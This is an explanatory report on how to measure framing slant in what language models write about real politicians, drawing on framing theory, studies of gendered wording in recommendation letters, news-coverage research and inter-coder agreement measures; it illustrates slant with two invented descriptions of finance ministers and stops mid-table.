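# Measuring framing slant in what AI models write about real people

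## What framing slant is and what an evaluation has to show

Framing slant is a systematic difference in how texts present one group of people compared with another, where the people's records do not explain the difference. The groups may be women and men, politicians from different regions, or members of opposing parties. This report covers text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people now use to look up public figures. Such a text can be slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate.

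An invented case shows how. Two finance ministers, a man and a woman, took office in the same year in neighbouring countries. Both hold doctorates in economics and both have two children. Colleagues describe both as decisive, hard-working and easy to get on with. Under each of them the deficit fell from 5 to 3 per cent of national income in three years, while rising exports lifted tax revenue. Each also won a pension reform after long talks with the unions, which protested anyway. A model writes of him:

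> A decisive economist with a doctorate, he cut the deficit from 5 to 3 per cent of national income in three years. He pushed a pension reform through parliament over union protests. Rising exports also lifted tax revenue.

And of her:

> Hard-working and popular with colleagues, she took office as rising exports were lifting tax revenue. She helped bring the deficit down from 5 to 3 per cent of national income in three years. After long talks with the unions, parliament passed her pension reform. She has two children.

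Each sentence would be just as true of the other minister.

| Difference | His description | Her description | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | "decisive" | "hard-working", "popular with colleagues" | He leads; she makes an effort and gets along |
| Verbs | "cut", "pushed through" | "helped bring down"; parliament "passed" | The results are his; she contributed to hers |
| Order | Exports come last | Exports come first | Exports are a footnote to his success and a cause of hers |
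| Choice of facts | Doctorate, union protests | Union talks, children | He has expertise and resolve; she has patience and a family |

### Framing, tone and trait words

The usual definition of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. A writer can also leave facts out, which Entman thought might matter as much as what is included. In a short description of a politician, cause and judgement matter most, such as who or what brought the deficit down and how good the minister is.

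Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when they were told that 200 would be saved, but by 22 per cent when they were told that 400 would die. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own assumptions. An evaluation of a model's text therefore measures only the text, and measuring its effect on voters requires a separate study.

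Tone is narrower than framing and refers to how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards the person it describes. Judging slant from tone requires a point of comparison, because some subjects are grim whoever writes about them. In *NeuS*, a study of neutral summaries of partisan news, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) noticed that even a neutral report of a deadly drone strike has a negative tone. Their measure therefore ignores any word that also appears in a neutral summary of the same event. Similarly, a minister who resigned over a bank collapse will have a more negative biography than one who did not, and that difference alone is not evidence of slant.

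Two texts can also agree in tone and differ in framing, as the ministers' descriptions do. They differ partly in their trait words, which ascribe a lasting quality to a person ("brilliant", "warm", "ambitious"). Psychologists sort much of this vocabulary into agentic language, which is about leading, deciding and achieving, and communal language, which is about caring, helping and getting along. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) divides agency into assertiveness ("ambitious", "self-confident") and competence ("intelligent", "talented"), and communion into warmth ("friendly") and morality ("fair", "honest"). Answers from 1,808 people in six countries fitted this scheme well, though these people were rating themselves. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people used much the same four components to judge politicians. Stereotypes can be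 flattering on one component and unflattering on another, so a description of someone as warm but not very able may score as neutral in tone.

Competence and assertiveness need separate scores. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, had 628 Americans describe men, women or themselves. Raters of both sexes thought men and women equally competent at getting tasks done. Female raters also saw women as equally independent and equally able to lead, but less assertive than men. An evaluator who counts "capable" and "forceful" in a single agentic category could therefore hide a real gap in the forceful words. Research on recommendation letters supplies finer word categories than competence and assertiveness.

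A competence attribution is a statement or implication about how able a person is, or about what caused their success. Attribution theory, a branch of psychology that goes back to the 1950s, names four common explanations for success and failure: ability, effort, the difficulty of the task, and luck. Ability and effort lie within the person and the other two outside. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, turned this into a test of language models with about 140,000 prompts. A typical prompt reports that a named person of a given nationality won a mathematics competition, and the model picks one of the four explanations. The score for each group is

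d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability that the model assigns to that explanation. A positive d after a success means that the credit goes to the person. Raj and colleagues found differences by gender, nationality, race and religion, some of them against the expected direction: Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men of the same groups.

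The formula has a weakness for political biography because it puts effort and ability on the same side. A model could call every man talented and every woman hard-working without changing d. Studies of people have a related problem. *He's Skilled, She's Lucky* (Swim and Sanna, 1996) pooled research on how observers explain men's and women's successes and failures. It found that for every explanation except effort, the strength of the result depended on researchers not having measured the explanations independently. Making a model choose one of four explanations risks the same problem, because choosing luck more often means choosing the others less often. The idea that observers credit men's success to skill and women's to luck is worth testing in a model, but the human evidence is too unclear for an evaluator to assume it is true.

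### What does not count as framing slant

Slant is different from factual error, and the usual tests for factual error do not detect it. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) notes that news organisations can frame a story "without necessarily saying anything that would fail a fact check". *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from two summaries of a BBC article, one written by a human and one by a model. The human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries are compatible with the facts, but only the model's wording suggests how the reader should feel about them.

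Open insult is also a separate matter. A filter for abusive language would pass both ministers' descriptions, because slant can consist entirely of compliments.

Framing slant is separate from uneven attention, which Haider and colleagues call selection bias. Their example is the ten front-page articles that *The New York Times* ran on Hillary Clinton's emails in the eight days before the 2016 election. Each article could have been accurate and neutral. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) found differences in both attention and portrayal. They swapped the names of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and other presidents in news articles and gave both versions to four summarisation models. The three models that composed their own sentences named Trump less often than other presidents in the same articles. These models also used the word "administration"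 less often when the article was about him, a framing slant that made him look more like a lone actor and less like the head of a government.

### Wording and choice of facts

Slant can enter a description through its wording or through the facts it includes. Lee and colleagues call these lexical and informational bias and illustrate them with headlines from American outlets of different leanings. After a fatal shooting in Portland, one headline used "suspect" and "protester" for the same people that another called "gunman" and "victim", which is lexical bias. When President Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, a right-leaning headline included his administration's claim that it had corruption concerns. This is informational bias, and rewording the headline would not remove it. A well-known example of lexical bias is "death tax" and "estate tax", which Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives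 Media Slant?*, identified as strongly Republican and strongly Democratic phrases for the same tax.

The two call for different evidence. An evaluator can count slanted wording directly in the text. But the evaluator can't notice that her description leaves out the doctorate without knowing that she has one, and that requires a list of facts about each person from outside the model. A word count on the ministers would pick up "decisive" and "helped" but miss the doctorate and the children. The position of the exports falls between the two, since both descriptions include that fact but in different places.

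### Why one text is almost never enough

Her description alone is weak evidence of slant, because "hard-working" may be accurate. Comparing it with his description strengthens the objection, but other explanations remain. Models usually produce a different text each time, so the next attempt might call her decisive. Even if the contrast persisted across twenty attempts, it would still concern only two people, and some real difference between them could explain the word.

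Slant is therefore a pattern across many texts about many people. Zhou and Tan say that political bias is hard to tell from a single article, and they used 157,648 articles that mentioned Trump but not Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. Even in a name swap, where only the name in the input changes, one pair of outputs can show at most that the name altered one summary. Finding out whether such changes run in a consistent direction takes many pairs.

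Another reason to compare is that no one knows what share of finance ministers deserve the word "decisive", so there is no correct rate to check a model against. Gentzkow and Shapiro had the same problem with newspapers and compared them with one another, without a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. An evaluator can similarly test whether a model uses the word at different rates for groups with similar records.

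### Three sources of a gap

Suppose the model uses "decisive" more often for men than for women across several hundred ministers. This could be because the men's and women's careers differ, because the texts the model learned from already describe them differently, or because the model adds a difference that is in neither the careers nor the texts.

Differences between biographies of men and women can reflect their subjects' careers rather than slant. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined 444,045 biographies of living people. Before matching, the words most typical of men's pages included "season", "League" and "club", because there are more male footballers. Once the researchers paired each woman's page with that of a man who shared her occupation and other characteristics, the sports terms dropped off the top of the list. Matching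 can even reverse a conclusion. Biographies of Asian Americans were longer on average than those in the unmatched comparison group (737.5 words against 711.4) but shorter than matched biographies (792.3 against 854.1). Differences that remain after matching may still come from the editors, from the newspapers they cite or from barriers that kept people out of powerful posts, and Field and colleagues could not always tell which.

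Slant is easier to separate from real differences when the trait is age, because official statistics record it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Yet women appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models trained on internet text associate women with youth. In résumés ChatGPT wrote for the study, women were younger and less experienced than men. *Gender and age stereotypes are reinforced by the internet and AI*, on the science site zientzia.eus, puts the age gap at 1.6 years on average over 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Real ages cannot account for that gap. It is harder to tell from these figures whether ChatGPT only repeated the internet's distortion or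 enlarged it. The same comparison with census data is not possible for traits such as decisiveness, which no census records.

The best way to see what a model adds is to hold its source fixed. Pastorino and Moosavi compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 summarisation systems, up to the generation of GPT-4, with the human-written ones. Three language models labelled each summary as framed or not, and the researchers corrected the resulting rates using 320 expert labels. About 53 per cent of the human summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the more capable systems had a higher rate. Some of the excess may come from the articles, if a system kept a frame that the human summariser dropped. The experiment is good evidence that models frame more than human summarisers do, but it did not compare groups of people, so it leaves open whether models frame women or left-wing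 politicians differently.

Which source an evaluator wants to detect depends on who needs the answer. A developer deciding whether to change a model's training mostly needs to know what slant the model adds. It matters little to a voter who reads the description, or a newsroom that publishes it, whether the model invented the slant or copied it, so both should count. Differences in people's careers may reflect real injustice, and a scholar of political careers may care about them most, but a model that reports them accurately is not slanting its description. An evaluation has to rule out these differences before it can attribute slant to the model or its sources.

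### The steps of an evaluation

1. Decide which features of framing to look for and which groups to compare.
2. Choose comparable people, either as matched pairs of real politicians or by changing only the name in an otherwise identical input.
3. Obtain many texts about each person from the model, and collect a reference text for each, such as an encyclopedia article.
4. Score the model's texts and the reference texts in the same way.
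5. Test whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter, and check whether the reference texts already contain it.

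## What research on recommendation letters looks for and what it found

Recommendation letters pose much the same problem as the descriptions of the two finance ministers. Their writers nearly always praise the person, so any difference between letters for men and letters for women has to be in the kind of praise. Researchers have therefore sorted the words in these letters into categories and compared how often each category appears in letters for women and for men.

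### The categories

Much of the scheme comes from linguistics and psychology. Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, read 312 letters for academics hired at a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, added lists of agentic and communal adjectives. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2022), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, reused a category of ability words from Schmader and colleagues' study of chemistry applicants.

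| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Agentic words | "assertive", "ambitious", "independent" |
| Communal words | "kind", "helpful", "tactful" |
| Standout words | "superb", "outstanding", "exceptional" |
| Effort or "grindstone" words | "hardworking", "conscientious", "thorough" |
| Ability words | "talent", "creative", "intellectual" |
| Doubt raisers | "a somewhat challenging personality", "will become better than average" |
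| Private life | "She is quite close to my wife" |
| Length | Number of words; whether basic information is missing |

The boundaries are loose. "Intellectual", for instance, is an agentic word for Madera, Hebl and Martin and an ability word for Eberhardt and colleagues.

Effort words are the hardest to interpret. Trix and Psenka worried about the stereotype that men succeed through ability, while women work hard to make up for a lack of it. They saw nothing wrong with the qualities effort words describe, and the strongest letter for a woman in their sample called her "thorough and careful". If readers hold the stereotype, "hardworking" does most harm when it replaces "talented" and little when it appears alongside it.

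A doubt raiser can be an open criticism, a hedge, faint praise or an irrelevant detail. "He is very active in church" contains no criticism, but a reader may wonder why the writer had nothing better to report. A compliment can also raise doubts. One recommender called a doctor's performance "especially impressive" given the turmoil in her personal life, then described her illnesses in detail.

Trix and Psenka also looked for what writers left out. In their view, a proper recommendation shows the writer's commitment to the applicant, gives specifics of her record and evaluates it. They called a letter that lacked any of these a "letter of minimal assurance".

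### Studies that found differences

Among the medical school letters, 34 per cent of those for women contained effort words, compared with 23 per cent of those for men. Doubt raisers appeared in 24 per cent of letters for women and 12 per cent of letters for men. Only minimal assurance was offered in 15 per cent of letters for women, compared with 6 per cent of letters for men. Letters for women averaged 227 words, compared with 253 for men.

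Standout words appeared in a similar share of letters for women (63 per cent) and men (58 per cent). Yet Trix and Psenka felt that the men's letters read as stronger, so they counted repetitions. Among letters with at least one standout word, the men's averaged 2.0 such words and the women's 1.5. "Research", a high-status word in a medical school, followed the same pattern. About half the letters for each sex used it, but of those, 62 per cent of the men's and 35 per cent of the women's used it more than once.

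These figures should be read with caution because the two researchers coded the letters themselves and knew each applicant's sex. They also had no letters for rejected applicants and could not reliably separate research posts from clinical ones, so some of the gap in "research" may reflect the type of post.

Madera, Hebl and Martin used a program that counts words from fixed lists to analyse 624 letters for applicants to a psychology department, adjusting for publications, honours, teaching and other parts of the applicants' records. Women's letters contained more communal adjectives and men's more agentic ones. A broader index of agency, which included words such as "earn", "know" and "think", showed no significant difference.

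A footnote in their paper weakens the result. Three people who did not know the hypotheses rated how agentic and how communal each description was. Their ratings correlated with the word counts at only 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The word lists therefore captured little of what the raters saw in the letters.

The same research group later studied doubt raisers in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and colleagues, 2018), again analysing 624 letters and controlling for applicants' records. Both male and female recommenders used more doubt raisers for women, but the gap was far smaller than at the medical school. According to The Daily Orange's *Study finds gender bias in recommendation letters for academic jobs*, 54 per cent of letters for women and 51 per cent of letters for men contained doubt raisers.

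The largest of these samples comes from economics, where Eberhardt and colleagues analysed almost 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates who applied to one British university between 2017 and 2021. They concentrated on the last 200 words of each letter, where economists usually sum up a candidate, and gave more weight to words that are rare across all letters. To check their word categories, they asked academic economists to sort the words, and the 195 who took part broadly agreed with the categories.

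Letters for women emphasized effort more than letters for men, by about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. This small gap remained after controlling for the candidate's university, field and publications. It also appeared when the researchers compared letters by the same writer for men and for women, mainly among writers who had recommended relatively few women. Letters for men and women did not differ in length or in their use of standout words. Women did not receive more negative remarks about where they might find a job, but they were 3 percentage points less likely to receive an explicitly positive one, such as "a star candidate". About 24 per cent of all letters contained such a remark.

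### Studies that found few differences, or differences in both directions

Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, expected to find bias against women in physics and mostly did not. They collected 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017, of which 1,161 were for posts in experimental particle physics at Fermilab, an American national laboratory, and the rest were for posts in psychology and sociology at Cornell University. Using eight standard word lists, they found few differences between letters for men and women. Writers did not describe men as more agentic or more outstanding, or women as more communal. Male physicists used about one more effort word per letter for women than for men. However, none of the word-list differences would have remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

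More than three quarters of the common words in the letters were on none of the lists, so the researchers also searched the whole vocabulary for words that appeared more often in letters for one sex. Two of the researchers, without knowing which sex each word was used for more often, picked out 63 that expressed a judgement of the candidate. The team then counted the letters that contained each word or a closely related word. In social science, 12 of the 16 terms whose frequency differed by sex were more common in letters for women, while in physics 9 of 11 were more common in letters for men, including "talented", "creative" and "innovative".

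In contrast, "brilliant" or a closely related word appeared more often in physics letters for women (8.6 per cent) than in those for men (3.4 per cent). A list that combines "brilliant" and "talented" can therefore show no gap even when writers use both words unevenly. But this finding rests on few letters, since the exact word "brilliant" occurred in only 16 letters for women and 28 for men. Bernstein and colleagues treat the results for single words as exploratory and put more trust in the overall pattern within each field.

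Medical letters since Trix and Psenka also give a mixed picture, which Bernstein and colleagues review:

| Study | Letters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messner and Shimahara (2008) | 763, ear, nose and throat surgery | More communal words for women; no gap in standout words or doubt raisers |
| Li and colleagues (2017) | 237, emergency medicine | More ability words and more communal words for women; no gap in effort words, standout words or doubt raisers |
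| Powers and colleagues (2020) | 2,625, orthopaedics | Small differences, which were absent from standardised letters |
| Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) | 2,834, orthopaedics | Similar language overall; minor differences in favour of women |

The review does not average these results. Still, the two studies in the table that counted doubt raisers found no gender gap in their use, so the two-to-one ratio found at the medical school in the 1990s is a poor guide to what an evaluator should expect elsewhere.

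### Whether the wording affects hiring

Madera, Hebl and Martin removed names and every sign of the applicant's sex from letters in their sample, then gave the letters to six psychology professors, who rated how willing they would be to hire each person. Letters with more communal language received lower ratings, while agentic language made no significant difference. Ratings did not differ significantly between male and female applicants, even though the women's letters were more communal. The researchers did not alter the wording of the praise, so the letters with more communal language may also have been weaker in other ways.

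Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Madera and colleagues had 305 university professors evaluate letters with and without doubt raisers, and some types of doubt raiser lowered the evaluations. The paper's abstract describes negative outcomes for both sexes, although The Daily Orange reported that doubt raisers did more harm to women. If each doubt raiser harms men and women equally, women are at a disadvantage only to the extent that their letters contain more of them.

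Effort words may affect men's and women's job prospects differently. In the economics data, women whose letters put more emphasis on effort were less likely to get a job at a top-200 institution, by about 2.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of emphasis. The difference for men was negligible. This is a correlation, and interviews and research papers also affect who gets a job.

In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) followed up earlier work with two experiments, one with more than 1,000 academic economists and one with about 1,100 people online. Some participants acted as referees and chose whether a candidate's letter stressed ability, effort or neither. Others acted as recruiters. The choice of letter affected who succeeded. Most referees picked the letter they thought would help most, but they underestimated how much an ability letter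 would help a woman. Recruiters favoured women over men with the same letter, but the less effective letters reduced that advantage. Where referees held stereotyped or uninformed views about gender, the advantage became a gap of about 5 per cent against women.

So a writer can disadvantage someone while trying to help them. None of these studies involved voters, who may look for different qualities in a politician than professors look for in a colleague.

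### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that words mean different things in different fields. The physicists used effort words about twice as often as the social scientists, for men and women alike, which suggests that "hardworking" may be plain praise in a field of huge collaborations. They also routinely wrote sentences such as "I cannot assess their analysis skills" to be exact about what they knew. Bernstein and colleagues did not count doubt raisers because that would have meant treating this caution as criticism.

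When the letters were written may also matter. The medical school letters date from the early 1990s, when gender bias in science received less attention than it does now. But the economics letters are more recent than the physics letters and still show a gap in effort words, so attitudes cannot simply have improved everywhere.

Another possible cause is the sex of the letter writer. In Bernstein and colleagues' social science sample, women wrote about half of the letters for women but only a third of those for men. Female writers in that sample also used more communal words, whether they were describing women or men. If a study didn't account for the writer's sex, this difference in style could look like a difference in how people see women. The writer's sex probably does not explain the result in psychology, because Madera, Hebl and Martin included it in their analysis.

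The candidates' quality is harder to account for, because publication counts are a poor measure of originality or of how someone treats colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues compared letters by men and by women about the same candidates. This comparison shows whether male and female writers differ, but it cannot show whether the female candidates deserved better letters than they received. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out that possibility.

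Finally, a word list ignores context. Madera, Hebl and Martin point out that their program counts "conscientious" as describing the applicant even if it describes her research assistant. One of their communal measures also counted words such as "children" and "family". Those words were more common in letters for women in Bernstein and colleagues' sample. This was apparently because more of the women studied children and families, much as sports terms were more common in men's Wikipedia biographies.

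### What to take over for model text

Counting effort, ability and standout words separately is the most useful method to borrow, because a single score for tone would hide the differences between them. Evaluators should also count repetitions, because a woman's economic policy may appear once in a model's text and a man's throughout. They should combine the word lists with an open search of the vocabulary and, where possible, hide the person's sex from anyone who judges the text by hand.

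Doubt raisers need a narrower definition for politicians. A recommendation letter is supposed to support its subject, so any reservation stands out, but a fair biography has to report failures and scandals. "She lost two elections" is a relevant fact, while "She proved more capable than many expected" is a doubt raiser unless the sources show that people did expect less of her. Mentions of family need similar care, since a politician may have made her family part of her campaign.

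Evaluators should not reuse the word lists unchanged. "Aggressive" counts as agentic in the psychology study but might be a criticism when applied to a prime minister, and "conservative" may name a party. Length is also a weaker signal than in a letter, where it may show how much effort the writer made. A model's answer may be short because the user asked for a short one or little information about the person exists.

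The hypothesis that women are described with more effort words is reasonable to test, but the use of "brilliant" in the physics letters is a reason not to assume the direction of a gap in advance.

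## What research on news coverage of politicians looks for and what it found

A model's description of a politician is more like a news report than a recommendation letter. Journalists have no duty to praise their subjects, and they choose from a wider range of facts, including a politician's family, poll ratings and policies. Communication researchers have compared coverage of male and female politicians since the early 1990s. They usually use content analysis, in which people or programs answer the same questions about every text and the researchers compare the answers across groups.

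### Turning framing into a coding scheme

Researchers first have to choose the unit to code. In *Framing European Politics*, Semetko and Valkenburg coded whole stories, 2,601 from newspapers and 1,522 from television, from around the time of a 1997 European summit in Amsterdam. They looked for five frames: responsibility for a problem, conflict, economic consequences, human interest and morality. Responsibility was the most common and morality the least common. But a single story can be favorable to one minister and unfavorable to another, so comparing people requires a smaller unit, such as one politician in one article.

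*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) uses an even smaller unit. Coders assign roles to each mention of a person or organisation, so the same person can play different roles within one article. The scheme has 22 roles grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) gives the example of an article on Bill Gates that mentions his spending on climate change but uses phrases such as "carefully constructed interview" to cast him as an antagonist, specifically a deceiver. The role shows what kind of wrongdoing the article implies, whereas a tone score would show only that the article is hostile. However, the three broad roles are too coarse for mild slant, since both of the finance ministers described earlier would count as protagonists.

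Researchers then write a codebook, which lists the questions along with rules and examples for answering them. For politicians, the questions might include:

- Does the text mention the person's partner or children?
- Does it describe their looks or clothes?
- Does it say how likely they are to win?
- Which policy issues does it connect them with?
- Does it present them as competent, or as incompetent?

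Coders have to answer from the text, not from their own opinions. Under the codebook for *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), a study of 428 news articles, coders had to mark Donald Trump as a hero if an article presented him as someone who could mitigate climate change, even if they disagreed.

### Checking that coders agree

If two people apply the same codebook and reach different answers, the results depend on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have at least two people code some of the texts independently. Suppose that two coders read ten descriptions and decide whether each presents the politician as decisive:

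| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Coder A: no | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

They agree on eight texts out of ten, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder says "yes" 30 per cent of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say "yes" to 9 per cent of texts (0.3 × 0.3) and "no" to 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

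kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. The coders gave 20 answers in all, 6 "yes" and 14 "no". Two answers drawn at random from these would differ 44 per cent of the time, whereas the coders actually differed on 20 per cent of texts:

alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.55

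The two measures are usually close. Alpha is more flexible, and *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains how to calculate it for any number of coders and for scales other than yes or no, even when some answers are missing. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so these two coders would need a clearer definition of "decisive".

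Percent agreement is especially misleading for rare features. If each coder had found only one decisive politician, and not the same one, they would still have agreed on eight texts out of ten, but kappa would have been −0.11, which is worse than chance.

Roles are hard to code reliably. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions*, even when at least two coders found the same role in an article, they gave exactly the same name for who played it only 41 per cent of the time. Some mismatches may be different names for the same person, but the researchers judged overall agreement to be low. Questions about concrete content, such as whether a text mentions children, should be easier to code reliably.

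High agreement between coders does not prove that their coding is right, because coders who share a prejudice can agree perfectly and still find a gap between groups that isn't there. Random disagreement tends to hide a real gap.

### What studies of news coverage found

Van der Pas and Aaldering (2020), in *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage*, reviewed 90 studies covering more than 25,000 politicians in more than 750,000 stories. The studies examined coverage of politicians' personal lives, viability (whether they can win), policy issues and character traits. Researchers expected stereotypes to affect all of these. If journalists associate women with private life and men with leadership, they may write more about a woman's family and express more doubt about her chances.

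For these kinds of content, the review counts studies rather than estimating the average size of a gap. The table below is based on an appendix to an earlier draft of *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage*, which lists the publications behind each result. The published review added four studies. A publication with several samples can count in more than one column.

| What coders measured | Expected to be higher for | Publications: higher for men | Publications: no gap | Publications: higher for women |
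|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of appearance | Women | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| Mentions of family | Women | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Mentions of the person's sex | Women | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Favourable view of their chances | Men | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Direct quotations | Men | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Professional background | Women | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Amount on policy issues | Men | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Amount on personality | Women | 1 | 9 | 5 |
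| Leadership traits | Men | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Favourable tone | Men | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The clearest pattern is that journalists wrote more about the appearance and families of women politicians than of men, and were more likely to mention women's sex. Even this evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests, because for 10 of the 19 that found more coverage of women's appearance, it is unknown whether the difference was statistically significant.

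Journalists also took a more favourable view of men's chances of winning and quoted men more often. Of the 35 studies that compared how much journalists wrote about the electoral race itself when covering women and men, 23 found no gap. An evaluator should therefore score how a text judges someone's chances separately from how often it mentions those chances. Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Canada.

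The evidence on policy issues is less clear. Several studies found that coverage linked men with "masculine" issues, such as defence and the economy, and women with "feminine" ones, such as health and education, but many others did not. Van der Pas and Aaldering think there may be a weak effect that small studies often miss.

Studies of stereotypical traits were also split, with about as many finding the expected pattern as finding no gap. The word lists may be part of the problem. The first study of this kind, by Kahn and Goldenberg, counted "strong leader" as masculine and "weak leader" as feminine, which mixes a stereotype about women with a judgment of how well someone leads.

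No consistent gap appeared in tone, even though the same body of research found clear differences in what journalists wrote about.

Behaviour that breaks a stereotype can also attract extra attention. In studies of Canadian leaders' debates, Gidengil and Everitt found that journalists described women in more aggressive terms and overemphasised their combative behaviour. These studies come from the same two researchers and cover only one country, but they are a reason to check whether a model calls women "combative" too often, as well as "warm".

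The review does estimate an average gap for visibility, which is the amount of attention politicians receive. It calculates the gap as the average woman's share of attention minus the average man's, with the two shares adding up to 100 per cent. Across 70 results, women were 3.6 percentage points behind, which is compatible with no gap. The difference was about 17 points in countries with proportional representation, or roughly 42 per cent of attention for the average woman and 58 per cent for the average man, but there was almost no gap in countries with majoritarian systems, such as the United States. All the proportional systems in the data were in Europe, so the cause might be something else about those countries. This is uneven attention rather than framing slant, but an evaluator who compares politicians from different countries needs to know about it.

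Many studies did not compare similar politicians, which is the main weakness of this research. Of the 70 results on visibility, 52 came from studies that did not adjust statistically for factors such as office or experience. Few studies accounted for how politicians presented themselves, including whether they made their families part of their campaigns. The studies were also narrow in scope, with 60 of the 90 covering the United States or Canada and 73 covering only election campaigns.

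### Leadership traits in Dutch newspapers

*Political Leadership in the Media* (Aaldering and Van der Pas, 2020), by the same two researchers, deals with several of these weaknesses. They analysed more than 200,000 articles from all twelve Dutch national newspapers between September 2006 and September 2012, looking for five traits that earlier research had found to matter to voters. The percentages below are the estimated share of articles mentioning a party leader that also discussed the trait, favourably or unfavourably.

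| Trait | What it covers | Male leaders | Female leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political craftsmanship | Competence, knowledge, experience | 4.54% | 3.01% |
| Vigorousness | Strength, confidence, decisiveness | 5.95% | 4.52% |
| Communicative skills | Being inspiring, charming, empathic | 4.92% | 3.79% |
| Integrity | Honesty, freedom from corruption | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Consistency | Stable views, predictable behaviour | No significant gap | No significant gap |

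A program did the coding, first finding articles that named a politician, using extra details such as the party when the surname was common. It then searched near the name for words and phrases from ten lists, one favourable and one unfavourable for each trait. The lists included negated phrases, so "not indecisive" counted as favourable for vigorousness.

The researchers who developed the lists had compared the program's results with hand coding of more than 4,000 articles, and the two agreed 93 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how well the program performs, because most articles do not discuss any given trait, and a program that never found one would also agree with the coders most of the time. A stricter agreement measure, the standardised Lotus coefficient, averaged 0.67.

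Only five of the 21 party leaders were women, and their parties were smaller, averaging about 8 seats in parliament compared with 19 for the men's. Aaldering and Van der Pas therefore adjusted for party size and for whether a leader was also a minister. They also repeated the analysis 21 times, leaving out a different leader each time, to check that no single leader accounted for the result. These checks make the finding more credible, but five women are still a small sample for drawing conclusions about female leaders in general.

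Newspapers wrote more often about men's vigour, and about their lack of it, than about women's, though the difference in favourable mentions was only marginally significant. So journalists were less likely to discuss women's leadership at all, rather than more likely to call women weak. This fits earlier research by Schneider and Bos, who found that people did not give female politicians the traits they associated with women in general, such as honesty. The stereotype of a female politician was vague and contained none of the traits voters want in a leader. An evaluator who looks only for extra communal words about women could therefore miss a shortage of leadership words.

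Results for cabinet ministers were weaker. Newspapers discussed male ministers' vigour more often, but there was no significant gap in political craftsmanship.

The study also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. When the researchers analysed individual articles, they found gaps between the coverage of men and women during the three election campaigns too. Their main analysis had found no statistically significant gaps in those periods, but it used weekly averages, and the campaigns covered only a few weeks.

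Aaldering and Van der Pas could not tell whether journalists or politicians caused the gaps. Female politicians may behave differently towards the press, for example. Research in Norway and Sweden found that female members of parliament had less frequent and less informal contact with journalists than their male colleagues.

### Whether coverage changes voters' judgements

Differences in coverage matter more if they affect what voters think. *Gender differences and similarities in news media effects on political candidate evaluations* (Rohrbach, Aaldering and Van der Pas, 2023) combined 50 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and 671 measured outcomes. In each experiment, participants read or saw coverage of a male or a female candidate, and the researchers varied some aspect of it, such as whether it mentioned the candidate's children. Three reviewers selected the experiments,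 and their agreement (alpha) was between 0.85 and 0.93, which shows that reviewers can agree closely when the criteria are clear.

Voters mostly responded to men and women in the same way. The table shows some of the gaps, in standard deviations, between ratings of women and men who received the same kind of coverage. A negative number means women were rated lower.

| Coverage | Judgement | Gap |
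|---|---|---|
| "Masculine" policy issues | Willingness to vote for the candidate | 0.02 |
| Agentic traits | How agentic the candidate seemed | −0.03 |
| Communal traits | Viability | −0.24 |
| The candidate's children | Viability | −0.44 |
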